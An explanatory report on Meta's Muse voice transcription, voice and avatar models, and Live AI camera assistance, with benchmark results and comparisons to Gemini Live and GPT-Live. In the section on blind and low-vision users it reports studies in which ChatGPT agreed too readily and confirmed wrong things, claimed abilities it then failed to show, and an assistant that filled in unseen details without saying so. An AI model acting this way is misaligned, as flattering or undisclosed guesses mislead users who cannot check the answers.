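Muse Voice Transcribe receives audio in 80-millisecond chunks and represents each chunk as one token. After each chunk, it either waits for more audio or outputs a word.

Four seconds of speech therefore make

4 / 0.08 = 50 chunks

and the model has 50 occasions to choose between listening and writing. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, four seconds contain about ten words. If the model writes one word at a time, it writes on ten of those occasions and listens on the other 40. An hour of sound comes to 45,000 chunks, which gives an idea of how much the model has to handle in a long meeting.

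Choosing when to write is difficult because the meaning of a sound often depends on what follows it. When someone says "a table for fif", the last word could be "fifteen" or "fifty". A model that writes immediately has to guess, while one that waits for two more chunks, or 160 milliseconds, may receive enough of the ending to distinguish them. Sometimes the model needs the whole next word, for example to distinguish "two", "too" and "to".

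Many streaming transcribers show each word a fixed time after the speaker says it. A longer delay gives better transcripts but holds back every word, even the obvious ones. Meta's alternative is "adaptive delay", which changes the delay for each word according to its difficulty, according to the company's launch statement, quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe with native support for five Indian languages*.

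An invented example shows what this can save. A model with a fixed delay of six chunks waits 480 milliseconds on every word. Another model waits two chunks on each of nine easy words and ten chunks on one hard word. Its average delay is

(9 × 160 + 1 × 800) / 10 = 224 milliseconds

which is less than half of 480, even though the hard word got considerably more listening time than the fixed delay allowed.

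The average delay doesn't fully reflect what a user notices, because a delay on the last word matters more than the same delay mid-sentence. The assistant can't complete its reply until it has the end of the request. The 800-millisecond wait on "fifty" therefore delays the answer if the word ends the sentence, but if it comes early, the model can take in the extra audio while the person is still speaking.

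### Why the reward is a product

Meta taught the model when to wait through reinforcement learning. The reward is the product of an accuracy term and a delay term:

reward = accuracy × promptness

Word error rate determines the first term. The second, called promptness here, falls as the delay grows. The example below uses invented scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) to compare the product of the two terms with their plain average.

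| Invented model | Accuracy | Promptness | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes nonsense immediately | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Writes perfectly, but far too late | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Is mediocre at both | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Is good at both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

With the average, a model that immediately writes nonsense earns more than one that is mediocre at both speed and accuracy, so training could push a struggling model towards nonsense. With the product, a zero for either speed or accuracy makes the whole reward zero.

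Multiplying accuracy by promptness also rewards a model more for improving whichever is lower. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.9 and a promptness of 0.4 earns a reward of 0.36. Raising accuracy by 0.1 increases the reward to 0.40, while raising promptness by 0.1 increases it to 0.45.

Even with a product, Meta still has to choose how quickly promptness should fall as the model waits. If it drops from 1 to 0.9 over half a second, the penalty for waiting is small and the model will listen for longer. If it drops to 0.3 over the same time, the model will have to guess more often. The choice should probably depend on the use, since someone dictating a letter can tolerate a delay that would be annoying in a conversation.

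The method works best on a model that already transcribes reasonably well. A model that gets almost every word wrong receives almost no reward at any speed, so it learns very little about timing from the reward.

### The accuracy test

Muse Voice Transcribe had a word error rate of 3.1% on the streaming test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Meta said in a statement published in Eastern Mirror that the model ranked first on the test's leaderboard as of 1 September.

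Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* defines the measure as

WER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the reference

where the reference is a transcript that people have checked. If someone says "turn left at the second bridge" and the model writes "turn left at second fridge now", it has dropped "the", replaced "bridge" and added "now". That makes three errors against six words, or 50%. An error rate of 3.1% is about one error in every 32 words.

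All errors count equally, regardless of how much they change the meaning. A transcript that drops "the" from "pass me the salt" scores the same as one that drops "not" from "do not call him". An assistant would easily handle the first error, but the second might lead it to call someone the user had told it not to call.

The test contains about eight hours of audio from three collections, according to Artificial Analysis' *音声文字起こしAIモデル・プロバイダーランキング*, the Japanese edition of the leaderboard. Half the score comes from AA-AgentTalk, a collection of speech of the kind people use with voice agents. VoxPopuli, which consists of speeches in the European Parliament, and Earnings22, which consists of company earnings calls, count for a quarter each. A model with error rates of 2%, 3% and 5% on the three would score

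0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.0%

so a good result on speech to agents can offset a fairly poor one on earnings calls. For judging an assistant, that is a sensible weighting.

Artificial Analysis (2026) had published results for Meta's rivals in June. The table sets them beside Meta's September score.

| Model | Word error rate, final text |
|---|---|
| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe (September) | 3.1% |
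| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.6% |
| Cartesia Ink-2, with external endpoints | 3.7% |
| OpenAI GPT Realtime Whisper | 5.1% |
| Mistral Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime | 5.3% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 6.7% |
| Deepgram Flux | 7.4% |
| Soniox | 11.9% |

At least one rival seems to have improved in the three months before Meta's model arrived. Van Weelie said Meta led Cartesia by 0.3 points in September, which would put Cartesia at about 3.4%.

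That lead is narrow, at a little over 200 words in eight hours of speech (0.3% of about 72,000 words, at 150 words a minute). The two models would be hard to tell apart by accuracy in ordinary English dictation. Meta's model is further ahead of the lower half of the table, where Deepgram Nova-3 made more than twice as many errors.

### Speed, speakers and price

A streaming transcriber usually shows provisional text first, then replaces it with a final version. The error rate of OpenAI's model fell from 7.5% in the first provisional text to 5.1% in the final version, and Mistral's fell from 9.6% to 5.3%. An app that acts on the early text from these models saves some time but gets many more mistakes. ElevenLabs' model had a 3.6% error rate in both versions, so an app using it would gain little accuracy by waiting.

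Artificial Analysis also measures the time to final text, starting when a separate speech detector marks the end of speech. ElevenLabs took 0.14 seconds in the June results. For models that allow it, the tester signals the model to finish at that moment. This makes the speed comparison fairer, but the timing does not show how well such a model detects the end of a turn by itself, so a model could do well in this test and still interrupt a person who pauses in the middle of a phone number.

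Word error rate leaves out speaker separation as well. If a model writes every word of an argument correctly but swaps the two speakers, its word error rate is zero. The usual measure for this task is

speaker error = (missed speech + false speech + speech given to the wrong person) / total speech

with everything counted in seconds. In a minute of talk, missing two seconds, inventing one and giving three to the wrong person makes 6/60, or 10%. Meta scored its own model on speaker separation, as van Weelie pointed out, so the evidence for that ability is weaker than the evidence for its transcription.

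Speaker separation could matter more to a voice assistant than another tenth of a point of accuracy, because speaker labels can help it ignore words from a television. The assistant still has to identify the user's label, perhaps by choosing the first voice it hears after the user presses the button.

Meta charges developers $3.00 per 1,000 minutes of audio, or 18 cents an hour. Prices in the June comparison ranged from $2 per 1,000 minutes for Soniox, the least accurate service, to $17. Cartesia cost $4 and ElevenLabs cost $6.50. Meta offered the lowest error rate at less than half of ElevenLabs' price, which is a stronger argument for the model than its narrow lead in accuracy. Developers can only use it as a paid service, because Meta did not release the weights.

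### A voice and a face from one stream

Meta publicly launched Muse Realtime Voice and Muse Realtime Avatar on 5 November, after previewing them at Connect 2026, its yearly conference. Users of the Muse app tap a phone icon to call their agent. They can use voice alone, show the avatar beside the written conversation, or show it full screen.

The voice model and the avatar model share one stream of data, according to IT之家's *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子”* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch. The voice model generates the agent's words and their delivery together. The avatar model uses the same stream to generate facial expressions, lip movements and gestures.

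Sharing a stream helps keep the voice and face consistent. For example, the reply "Really?" can be delighted or doubtful. In a conventional chain, the language model outputs only the word, the speech synthesiser selects a tone, and an animation program then infers the facial expression from the finished sound. If that inference is wrong, the face can look doubtful while the voice sounds delighted. When the stream already includes the manner of speaking, the voice and face both follow it, so the animation program does not have to guess from the sound.

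The avatar video is 448 pixels wide and 768 high, which suits an upright phone, and runs at 25 frames a second. The system therefore has to deliver a new frame every 40 milliseconds on average, or the face will freeze. Each frame has about 344,000 pixels, roughly a sixth of a full high-definition picture, which makes it easier to keep up. A cartoon character on a phone probably doesn't need more detail. The default avatar is a cartoon nicknamed Jolly, which users can replace with a person, an animal or another character.

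Meta reported a delay of about 870 milliseconds between the end of the user's speech and the first sound and picture. People in conversation often leave only about 200 milliseconds between turns, so users will probably notice the delay, though it is short enough for a conversation to work.

The system may use part of the 870 milliseconds to make sure the user has finished speaking. If it waits through 400 milliseconds of silence, it has 470 left to send data over the network, prepare a reply and produce the first sound and frame.

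Meta's announcement, reproduced in WebWire's *Give Your Muse a Voice*, describes the avatar as reacting while the user talks, so that the user can tell it is following. A nod has an advantage over a spoken "mm-hm" because it makes no sound that the microphone could pick up as speech.

Users can also interrupt, and when there is an avatar, the app has to stop the picture along with the sound. A face that keeps mouthing words after its voice has stopped would be stranger than a voice that stops late. Taking the picture and sound from one stream should make this simpler.

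The app offers hundreds of voices, and users can change them at any time. Meta's examples are a voice with a New Yorker's energy and one with a pirate's flair.

### Talking to an agent that is doing something else

Muse differs from Meta AI mainly in what it does after the user speaks. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as more proactive than typical chatbots and able to work for longer. Each agent runs on its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in Meta's cloud, so a job does not depend on the user's phone.

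This suits voice quite well. A user out for a walk can ask the agent to look into hotels in Lisbon and keep talking about which part of the city to stay in while the agent searches in the background. The 870-millisecond figure covers only the start of a spoken response. Comparing six hotels will take longer, and the agent can talk about something else in the meantime.

It also makes mishearing more serious. If a voice assistant mishears a question, the user gets a useless answer and asks again. An agent that mishears an instruction may spend several minutes on the wrong job, or buy the wrong thing, since Muse can make purchases. Meta suggests using the voice mode on a walk or when the user's hands are full, when people are unlikely to check a transcript on the screen.

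Meta's other suggestions carry less risk. Users can practice speaking aloud for a job interview, presentation or pitch. For an interview, the choice between voice only and a full-screen face could matter, because many people find it harder to speak fluently when someone appears to be watching them.

### Which product uses which model

| Model | What it does | Where Meta offered it at launch |
|---|---|---|
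| Muse Voice Transcribe | Writes down speech, labels speakers, detects the end of a turn | Dictation in Meta AI for Mac and in Muse Code; Meta Model API |
| Muse Realtime Voice | Produces the spoken side of a live conversation | Muse app |
| Muse Realtime Avatar | Produces the matching face and gestures | Muse app |

Meta AI received one of the three models, but for dictation. On a Mac, the user speaks and the words appear as text in whichever program is open. Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, uses the model in a similar way. Dictation needs accurate transcription and has to allow for pauses, but there is no spoken reply, so the problems of echo and interruption mostly disappear.

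Muse Voice Transcribe would also fit on the input side of Voice Conversations. It handles changes of language and the end of a turn, and it produces text, which any version of Muse Spark can read. But plain text loses the user's tone of voice, as it did in Meta AI's first voice mode in 2024. Meta did not list Voice Conversations among the model's uses at launch, so the connection remains a guess.

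The November voice mode has not reached the Meta AI app, as far as Meta's announcement and the coverage of it show. Gangwar reported that it was available only in the Muse app, on phones, the web and Mac, and only in the United States. Voice conversations in the Meta AI app therefore still use the feature from May, without the avatars, and the 870-millisecond figure does not apply to them.

Meta said voice conversations with Muse were also "coming soon" to its AI glasses and to another product called Muse Charm. The glasses already run Meta AI, so wearers may end up with two Meta voice assistants on the same device.

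## Live AI: asking about what the camera sees

Live AI adds a live camera view to a spoken conversation, so the user can keep asking about what is in front of the phone without stopping to take a photo. Someone at a kitchen sink could ask which valve shuts off the cold water, then move the camera closer and ask which way it turns. The assistant has to handle pauses and interruptions, as it does in Voice Conversations, and also work out which moment of the video each question is about.

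### From the glasses to the phone

Until December 2024, Meta's Ray-Ban glasses answered visual questions by taking a single photo and analysing it, according to Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta glasses just got their most futuristic AI update yet*. On 16 December, Meta (2024) began releasing Live AI to glasses owners in its early access programme in the US and Canada. They could ask questions without saying "Hey Meta" each time, interrupt, and refer to things from earlier in the session. Meta warned that the feature might make mistakes and promised that it would eventually offer suggestions before the wearer asked for them. The assistant ran on Llama at the time, according to MediaPost's *Meta Rolls Out Live AI Features On Ray-Ban Glasses*.

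Meta began releasing Live AI more widely in English in the same two countries in May 2025, according to its *AI glasses release notes* (2026). In July 2025, a member of AppleVis, a site for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, wrote in the discussion *Ray-banMeta glasses and live AI?* that Live AI was unavailable in Texas and Illinois. The claim is plausible because Meta's release notes list a photo-editing feature as unavailable in the same two states. In February 2026, Meta added an option for more detailed descriptions during Live AI sessions, intended mainly for people with poor sight.

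The phone version came 17 months after the first release on glasses. Muse Spark reached the glasses themselves at the end of June.

According to Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*, the wearer starts and stops each session. The camera and microphone stay on during the session unless the wearer pauses it, which turns both off. After a pause, the assistant can still refer to the earlier conversation. Meta's May announcement did not describe the phone controls or give a maximum session length.

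### A camera in the hand or on the face

The camera on a pair of glasses points roughly where the wearer's head is facing and leaves both hands free, which suits two-handed tasks such as cooking or plumbing repairs. A phone takes up a hand unless the user props it up, and then its view stays fixed.

But a phone can reach places a head can't, such as behind a washing machine, and its screen shows the user what the camera sees. Someone wearing glasses without a display can only guess whether the valve is in view. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, lists head movement, framing, distance and obstructions among the factors that continually affect what the camera captures. Phone users face most of these problems too, but they can see and correct some of them.

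Live AI quickly drains the small batteries in smart glasses. The Verge (2024) reported that the first version would work for roughly 30 minutes at a time, and Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta tips and tricks* estimated that newer glasses might last an hour. Meta advertises up to eight hours of mixed use for second-generation Ray-Bans, so Live AI may drain them about eight times as fast. A phone has a much larger battery, but it has to power the screen as well as the camera and the connection. On a phone, the amount of video the model can hold at once may limit long sessions.

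### How a model handles live video

A phone camera recording 30 frames a second produces 18,000 frames in ten minutes, most of them nearly identical to the one before. Live video systems therefore usually sample only one or two frames a second, according to *Realtime-Bench* (2026).

Sampling misses anything that happens between two frames. If a light on a boiler flashes for a fifth of a second, a system that samples once a second has a one-in-five chance of catching the flash. This is a weakness for repairs, since some appliances signal a fault by the number of times a light blinks.

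An image encoder then turns each sampled frame into tokens, which the language model processes along with the conversation's tokens. More tokens per frame can preserve more detail, such as the small print on a label, but they take longer to process and fill more of the model's context window, the amount of material it can process at once.

The model also has to connect the user's words to the right frame. Suppose the person at the sink asks "What's this for?" while the camera is on a valve. The assistant waits half a second to make sure they have finished speaking, and by then the camera has drifted to a drainpipe. A system that looks only at the latest frame will explain the drainpipe instead of the valve.

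The system can avoid this by keeping the speech and the frames in the order they arrived, so that the word "this" is next to the picture of the valve. If it turns speech into text first, it needs to record the time of each word. Even the right frame may contain two valves and a hose, and then the model has to rely on a pointing finger, the centre of the picture or the previous question. Meta has not explained how Live AI matches a spoken question to an object in view.

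The view can also change while the assistant is talking. *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026) presents a model that keeps processing frames as it answers. It outputs a silence marker when nothing relevant has changed, and it can break off an answer when a new frame makes it out of date. The paper demonstrates this behaviour on video but does not measure how quickly the model corrects itself or how often it is right to stay silent.

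### A token budget for ten minutes

Meta has not published Live AI's frame rate or the number of tokens it uses per frame. The calculation below is only illustrative and uses figures for a comparable system, Google's Live API, which developers use to build voice and camera assistants. *Manage sessions for the Live API* lists 258 tokens per second of video and 25 per second of audio. At one frame per second, that is 258 tokens per frame.

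Ten minutes is 600 seconds, so

video: 600 × 258 = 154,800 tokens

sound: 600 × 25 = 15,000 tokens

total: 169,800 tokens

Google's context window holds 128,000 tokens. At 283 tokens a second, it would fill up in about seven and a half minutes, not counting the assistant's replies. At two frames a second, with the same number of tokens per frame, it would fill up in about four minutes.

Google's default limit for video with sound is only two minutes. Google attributes this to the context window, but two minutes uses about 34,000 tokens, far less than the 128,000 the window holds. A window of 32,000 tokens would fill in just under two minutes, so the limit may be left over from an older model, though that is a guess. According to Google's *Start and manage live sessions*, a session that exceeds the limit ends unless the developer turns on compression, which keeps the stored material within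 the window.

There are several ways to make ten minutes fit. A system might keep every frame from the last minute, one frame in ten from the nine minutes before that, and a written transcript in place of the sound:

recent frames: 60 × 258 = 15,480 tokens

older frames: 54 × 258 = 13,932 tokens

transcript of about 1,500 words: roughly 2,000 tokens

This comes to about 31,400 tokens, less than a fifth of the original total, but the remaining frames may not show objects that appeared only briefly. If a screwdriver was in view for four seconds six minutes ago, there is only a 40% chance that one of the remaining frames shows it. The system could instead save a text note, such as "screwdriver on the windowsill", which uses very few tokens. But it would have to do so before anyone asked about the screwdriver.

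Two of the questions Meta suggests for the glasses depend on this sort of memory. The assistant can answer "How much salt did you say I needed for that stew recipe?" from the transcript. The transcript also helps with "Was this landmark built at the same time as the last one?" if the assistant has already named the previous landmark. If the user walked past it without asking, the system needs an earlier camera frame or a note.

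### Answering questions and speaking up unasked

A live assistant can wait for a question, or it can watch for something and speak up when it happens. Current models are much better at answering questions than at speaking up unprompted.

*Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with 400 short videos of everyday situations, 277 synthetic and 123 real. In 290 of them, the assistant had to help at least once, for example by warning of a hazard or reporting that a lift door had opened. In the other 110, it was supposed to say nothing. The researchers gave twelve systems a written task and about one frame a second, without showing them later frames. A reply counted only if it was correct and started within a set time. To get a whole video right, a system had to make every necessary reply and no unwanted ones.

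They also asked multiple-choice questions about the content of the videos. The table compares three of the systems with the average of four people.

| | Videos needing help, handled entirely correctly | Necessary replies, correct and on time | Silent videos with no unwanted reply | Content questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53.1% | 62.3% | 91.8% | 82.1% |
| MOSS-VL | 4.5% | 5.8% | 82.7% | 18.5% |
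| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.8% | 3.4% | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| JoyAI | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Live came close to the human score on the content questions, but in 84% of the cases that called for a reply, it said nothing from that point on. JoyAI caught more events than any other system but talked so much that it never got a whole video right. When Hong and colleagues reminded the systems of their task, the share of necessary replies rose by as much as 17 percentage points, but the reminders also added about 4.6 unwanted replies for every minute in which the assistant should have been silent.

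Meta's May announcement presents Live AI as a way to ask questions, so Gemini's 78% is a better guide to ordinary use than its 4%. But picking an answer from a list is easier than answering an open question. People will also naturally say things like "Tell me if I'm about to undo the wrong nut", which requires the ability these systems lack.

Other researchers have found the same weakness. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on real-life video and found that they were poor at judging when to respond. Extra training improved a small model on some tasks, but unevenly. *A Low-Latency Interactive System for Real-Time Video Understanding Based on VLMs* (2026) compared example answers from six systems. All of them could broadly describe the current scene, but they differed more in how well they remembered earlier events or responded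 when something happened later. Meta's 2024 promise of unprompted suggestions therefore looks considerably harder to keep than its promise of answers.

### How models misread pictures

Even when the user asks a clear question about the current view, the model may misread the picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. More than half came with an image. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

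The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer each of the four variants correctly four times, the average fell to 85.8%. This matters in a live session because someone might ask a dozen similar questions while moving the camera around, and is unlikely to keep checking the answers after getting ten good ones.

The 18 models gave 5,552 wrong answers in 58,752 attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of those wrong answers, but visual errors affected only roughly 12% of the answers to questions with images. That rate is probably lower in everyday use, because the average includes small, cheap models and Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

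Errors about position, direction or path were the most common, at 31% of all wrong answers. Miscounted objects made up another 23%. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16% of failed cases. In 40% of all failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, the kind of mistake a user is least likely to notice.

Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. If Muse Spark behaves similarly, Live AI loses little accuracy by answering quickly, and a slower mode would fix few of its visual mistakes.

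Users may not get much warning of a mistake, either. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in only 7% of the cases where they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 39% for Anthropic's. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so a hedge may not be a reliable sign of a mistake.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses across a larger set of 2,876 visual questions, also chosen to be easy for people. Live video from a phone adds motion, glare and bad framing to these difficulties.

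### When the user cannot check the answer

Blind and low-vision people have used camera assistants more seriously than most users, and studies of their experiences show what happens when someone cannot easily check an answer by looking.

Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, had eight blind or low-vision people use ChatGPT's live video mode for everyday tasks, such as finding an umbrella in a room and choosing a snack. ChatGPT did well when the camera was steady and the answer was in view. When one participant held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa, it correctly read 70%, 55% and 65% from the labels. It also told another participant to tilt a bar to reduce the glare, which worked.

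ChatGPT did badly when participants asked it to keep watching. One man asked it to tell him when it could read the main label on a spice jar as he turned it. It agreed, then said nothing while he turned the jar all the way round. Another participant had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times. ChatGPT also told people it could describe the scene continuously as they moved, but then failed to do so. It sent one woman towards a staircase behind her that did not exist.

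That version of ChatGPT dates from December 2024, and newer models read images much better. But the spice jar case closely resembles situations in which Gemini 3.8 Live failed to speak up in late 2026, so this problem has persisted through several generations of models.

A fluent answer can also make it hard to tell that the camera missed something. A participant in *Sighted by Default* (2025) complained that an assistant used the internet to fill in parts it could not see clearly, without disclosing this. Of the seven participants who had used AI assistants, three said delays made the assistants unusable in fast-changing situations.

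When an assistant made small errors, participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often blamed their own camera angle or the lighting. This is sometimes correct, but it lets the system's errors go unnoticed, and a user who then holds the phone more carefully may trust the next wrong answer more.

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) cites an older diary study in which only 32% of 316 descriptions matched how a person would have described the scene. Blurry and dark photos caused many of the problems. The study covered photo apps that used earlier models, so the figure is not an estimate for Live AI, though blurry images may still cause problems.

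### Reviews of Live AI, and the missing test of Muse Spark

Reviewers of Live AI on the glasses complained more about its usefulness than its accuracy. The Verge's *Live AI on Meta's smart glasses* said it could feel magical when it worked but often felt like "Captain Obvious", and that it was hard to know when to use it. Digital Watch's *Meta's smart glasses with AI* also criticised its limited practical use and awkward learning curve, but Android Central found it convenient for long conversations about one subject.

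Early users also had trouble with connections. In *Meta's Smart Glasses Gain Live AI and Live Translation*, an AppleVis discussion from December 2024, one member reported that the glasses kept disconnecting, with or without Live AI. Another member, who owned two pairs, could not get the second to connect to Live AI.

None of this evidence shows how well Live AI works with Muse Spark. Neither Kelly and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues tested a Meta model, and Chang and colleagues tested ChatGPT. The early users of Live AI had a version that ran on Llama, an older model.

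SiliconANGLE's *Meta makes Muse Spark 1.1 available to consumers, debuts new Facebook features* (2026) also reported in July that consumers were getting version 1.1 of the model. The upgrade may have improved Live AI, but Meta has not published any results for it. The closest test of Muse Spark is Meta's experiment with missing charts, in which the first version sometimes described an image it had not received.

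### The landmark and the household repair

Of Meta's two examples, the landmark is close to an ideal case for Live AI. It is large and stands still, and there are many photographs of it online. The user asks a direct question, so the assistant does not have to decide when to speak. The most likely failure is that the model mistakes one church for another and gives the history of the wrong one. The phone's location could help prevent this, but Meta has not said whether Live AI uses it. Such a mistake would do a tourist little harm, and they could often check the answer against a plaque.

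A household repair begins with the same sort of question. If the user asks what a part is called, and the part is clean, well lit and numbered, the evidence suggests that a good model will usually answer correctly. Guiding someone through the repair is much harder. Under a sink, pipes overlap and valves are partly hidden, and the user needs to know which valve to turn, in which direction and how far. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models had trouble with positions, directions and partly hidden objects.

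The assistant would also have to notice mistakes. In one of Hong and colleagues' videos, someone assembles a toy car. One system commented in the first second, then said nothing when the person attached an arm incorrectly more than 20 seconds later. A user can instead ask "Is that right?" after each step, but Chang and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to agree too readily and sometimes confirmed things that were wrong.

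*Lost in Instructions* (2026) studied blind participants who used AI tools to turn product manuals into step-by-step instructions for assembling, operating and fixing things. They got fewer than half of the steps right, and nobody finished a task without help. Sighted users of Live AI should do better because they can compare the instructions with what is in front of them, but a beginner may not know what to look for.

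A confident wrong answer does the most harm when the user acts on it at once and has no other way to check it. If the assistant picks the wrong water valve, the mistake is obvious because the tap keeps running after the user turns the valve. With gas or mains electricity, the first sign of a mistake may be an accident. A camera cannot show whether a wire is live, and checking that requires a voltage tester. Even if the assistant correctly reports that a switch is off, the wire may still be unsafe to touch because someone wired the switch incorrectly.

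For people who cannot see well, many more questions belong in this group. One wrong digit on a medicine label, for example, can mean a wrong dose. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* said, "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%." According to *More Than Just Access* (2026), blind and low-vision people still keep high-stakes tasks for a person they trust. Meta's glasses can connect them by video call to a sighted volunteer through Be My Eyes. Android Central reported that Meta does not want people to rely on the glasses to get around, because the information may be inaccurate.

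## Gemini Live and other rival voice and camera assistants

Gemini Live, the spoken mode of Google's Gemini assistant, is the closest rival to Meta's new features. Users can interrupt it, share their phone's camera and ask about what it shows. Tom's Guide compared the two companies' voice modes in 2024 and 2025, when Meta AI could not yet see through a phone camera. The May 2026 update made the products much more alike.

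### Gemini Live before and after May 2026

Google introduced Gemini Live in 2024 for free-flowing conversation and left complex typed questions to the ordinary Gemini, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk*. At first it spoke only English and had no camera feature. PhoneArena's *Google's Gemini Live is now available to all free users* listed ten voices when Google opened Gemini Live to everyone on Android. Google later added support for more than 40 languages, according to PhoneArena's *Google's Gemini Live goes multilingual and integrates with more apps*.

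heise online's *Android and iPhones* reported that Google announced camera and screen sharing for Gemini Live in April 2025, at first free only on certain phones, and opened both to all Android and iOS users after its I/O conference that year.

By the time of Meta's launch, Gemini Live was available in more than 45 languages and over 150 countries, according to Google's *Gemini Live*. Google suggested using it for step-by-step help with fixing a coffee machine, much like Meta's household repair example. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*, the app ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a March 2026 model that Google described as better at detecting pitch and emotion and more reliable in noise.

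According to Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live*, the Guided Vision option plays audio cues while the user shares the camera, for example to help them read a small label. Connected Apps let the assistant add calendar events or look for nearby restaurants. If the user locks the phone, screen sharing stops and does not resume by itself.

Since May, Google has mostly extended Gemini Live to everyday tasks. In August, *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (Joshi, 2026) announced hands-free management of a Gmail inbox, a spoken Daily Brief, and access to Gemini Spark, an agent for longer tasks that is unrelated to Meta's Muse Spark. A live translation option began to appear in September, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Live's latest upgrade makes talking across languages easier* (2026). In October, Google put photos, files, screen sharing and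 Google Drive under a single button, according to ADSLZone's *Google modifica Gemini Live con un nuevo botón para compartir fotos* (2026).

| | Gemini Live, May 2026 | Gemini Live, December 2026 | Meta AI as announced in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phone camera | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with no date |
| Screen sharing | Yes | Yes | Not announced |
| Tools | Calendar, restaurant search and other connected apps | Also Gmail, Daily Brief, Gemini Spark and live translation | Pictures, maps, Reels and other recommendations |
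| Languages | More than 45 | 45 or more | Switching in mid-conversation; no list |
| Countries | More than 150 | 150 or more | None named |
| Price | Free | Free, but Daily Brief and Gemini Spark need a paid plan | Free |

Google has also replaced the underlying model twice. Li (2026) covered the first change, on 15 September, in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* describes that model as able to work on background tasks while it speaks and to narrate its progress.

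The second came on 2 December, when *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced a faster successor. According to the announcement, which Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* reproduces, Gemini 4 Live begins replying after 0.39 seconds, compared with more than a second for Gemini 3.8 Live. Its score on Tau Voice v2, which tests how well voice agents complete tasks, rose from 65.1% to 79.6%. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026) puts the improvement at about 14%, but it is 14.5 percentage points, or 22% of the earlier score. Google reports the higher score for the model's high thinking level and does not say whether the 0.39 seconds also applies at that level, so a user may not get both at once.

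### GPT-Live: a voice model without a turn detector

OpenAI released GPT-Live, which now runs ChatGPT's voice mode, on 8 July 2026. OpenAI presented it as its third voice design. The first chained speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis. The second, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound in a single model but still waited for silence before replying, so a short pause or a passing noise could make it respond at the wrong moment.

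In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) traced the problem to the turn detector, a tiny model that estimates when the user has finished speaking. The much larger language model could not start until the detector had produced its estimate.

GPT-Live streams audio continuously into and out of its voice model, with no detector in the audio path. Many times a second, the model either speaks, keeps listening, pauses, interrupts or calls a tool. If someone says "Remind me to call, um" and stops to think of the name, the model can use both the hesitant tone and the unfinished sentence as cues to wait or say "mhmm".

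GPT-Live passes hard questions to a larger model, GPT-5.5 at launch, because it has to keep talking and cannot also spend ten seconds thinking. Uberti and Malkani write that they kept the wait short by having the server start a session with the larger model, and load the conversation so far, as soon as a voice session opens. The larger model then already has the background when a hard question comes and can begin at once. Its answer returns on a separate path, so a slow search delays only its own result, and the voice model can ask a follow-up question in the meantime.

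The system still uses turns in some places. ChatGPT shows the conversation as a list of messages, and parts of its safety checks and usage statistics are designed for one speaker at a time. A server therefore uses partial transcripts and timing to guess whose turn it was, and it treats the newest message as provisional until one speaker has been talking for long enough. A wrong guess now makes the transcript untidy instead of cutting somebody off.

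Long conversations raise the same memory problem as long camera sessions. To handle it, OpenAI prepares a second copy of the voice model with a compressed version of the conversation while the first copy keeps talking, then switches to the second. Compressing the memory of a single running copy would have caused a pause.

The engineers also shortened the start of a call. Their connection needs one network round trip before sound can flow, instead of the usual six. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, that saves a quarter of a second. In 2025, Meta's engineers handled the same delay by storing the user's first words until the connection opened. The two methods would work well together.

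At launch, GPT-Live did not support video or screen sharing. The developer version did not accept images or video either, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*. ChatGPT users who wanted video or screen sharing had to go back to an older voice mode and give up GPT-Live's better conversation. Meta AI's users faced a similar choice in 2025, between the full-duplex demo and a mode that could look things up.

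Full-duplex voice models already existed. *One model talks another one thinks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, and an Nvidia model built on Moshi. The article credits OpenAI with bringing the combination of a talking model and a thinking model to a mass audience.

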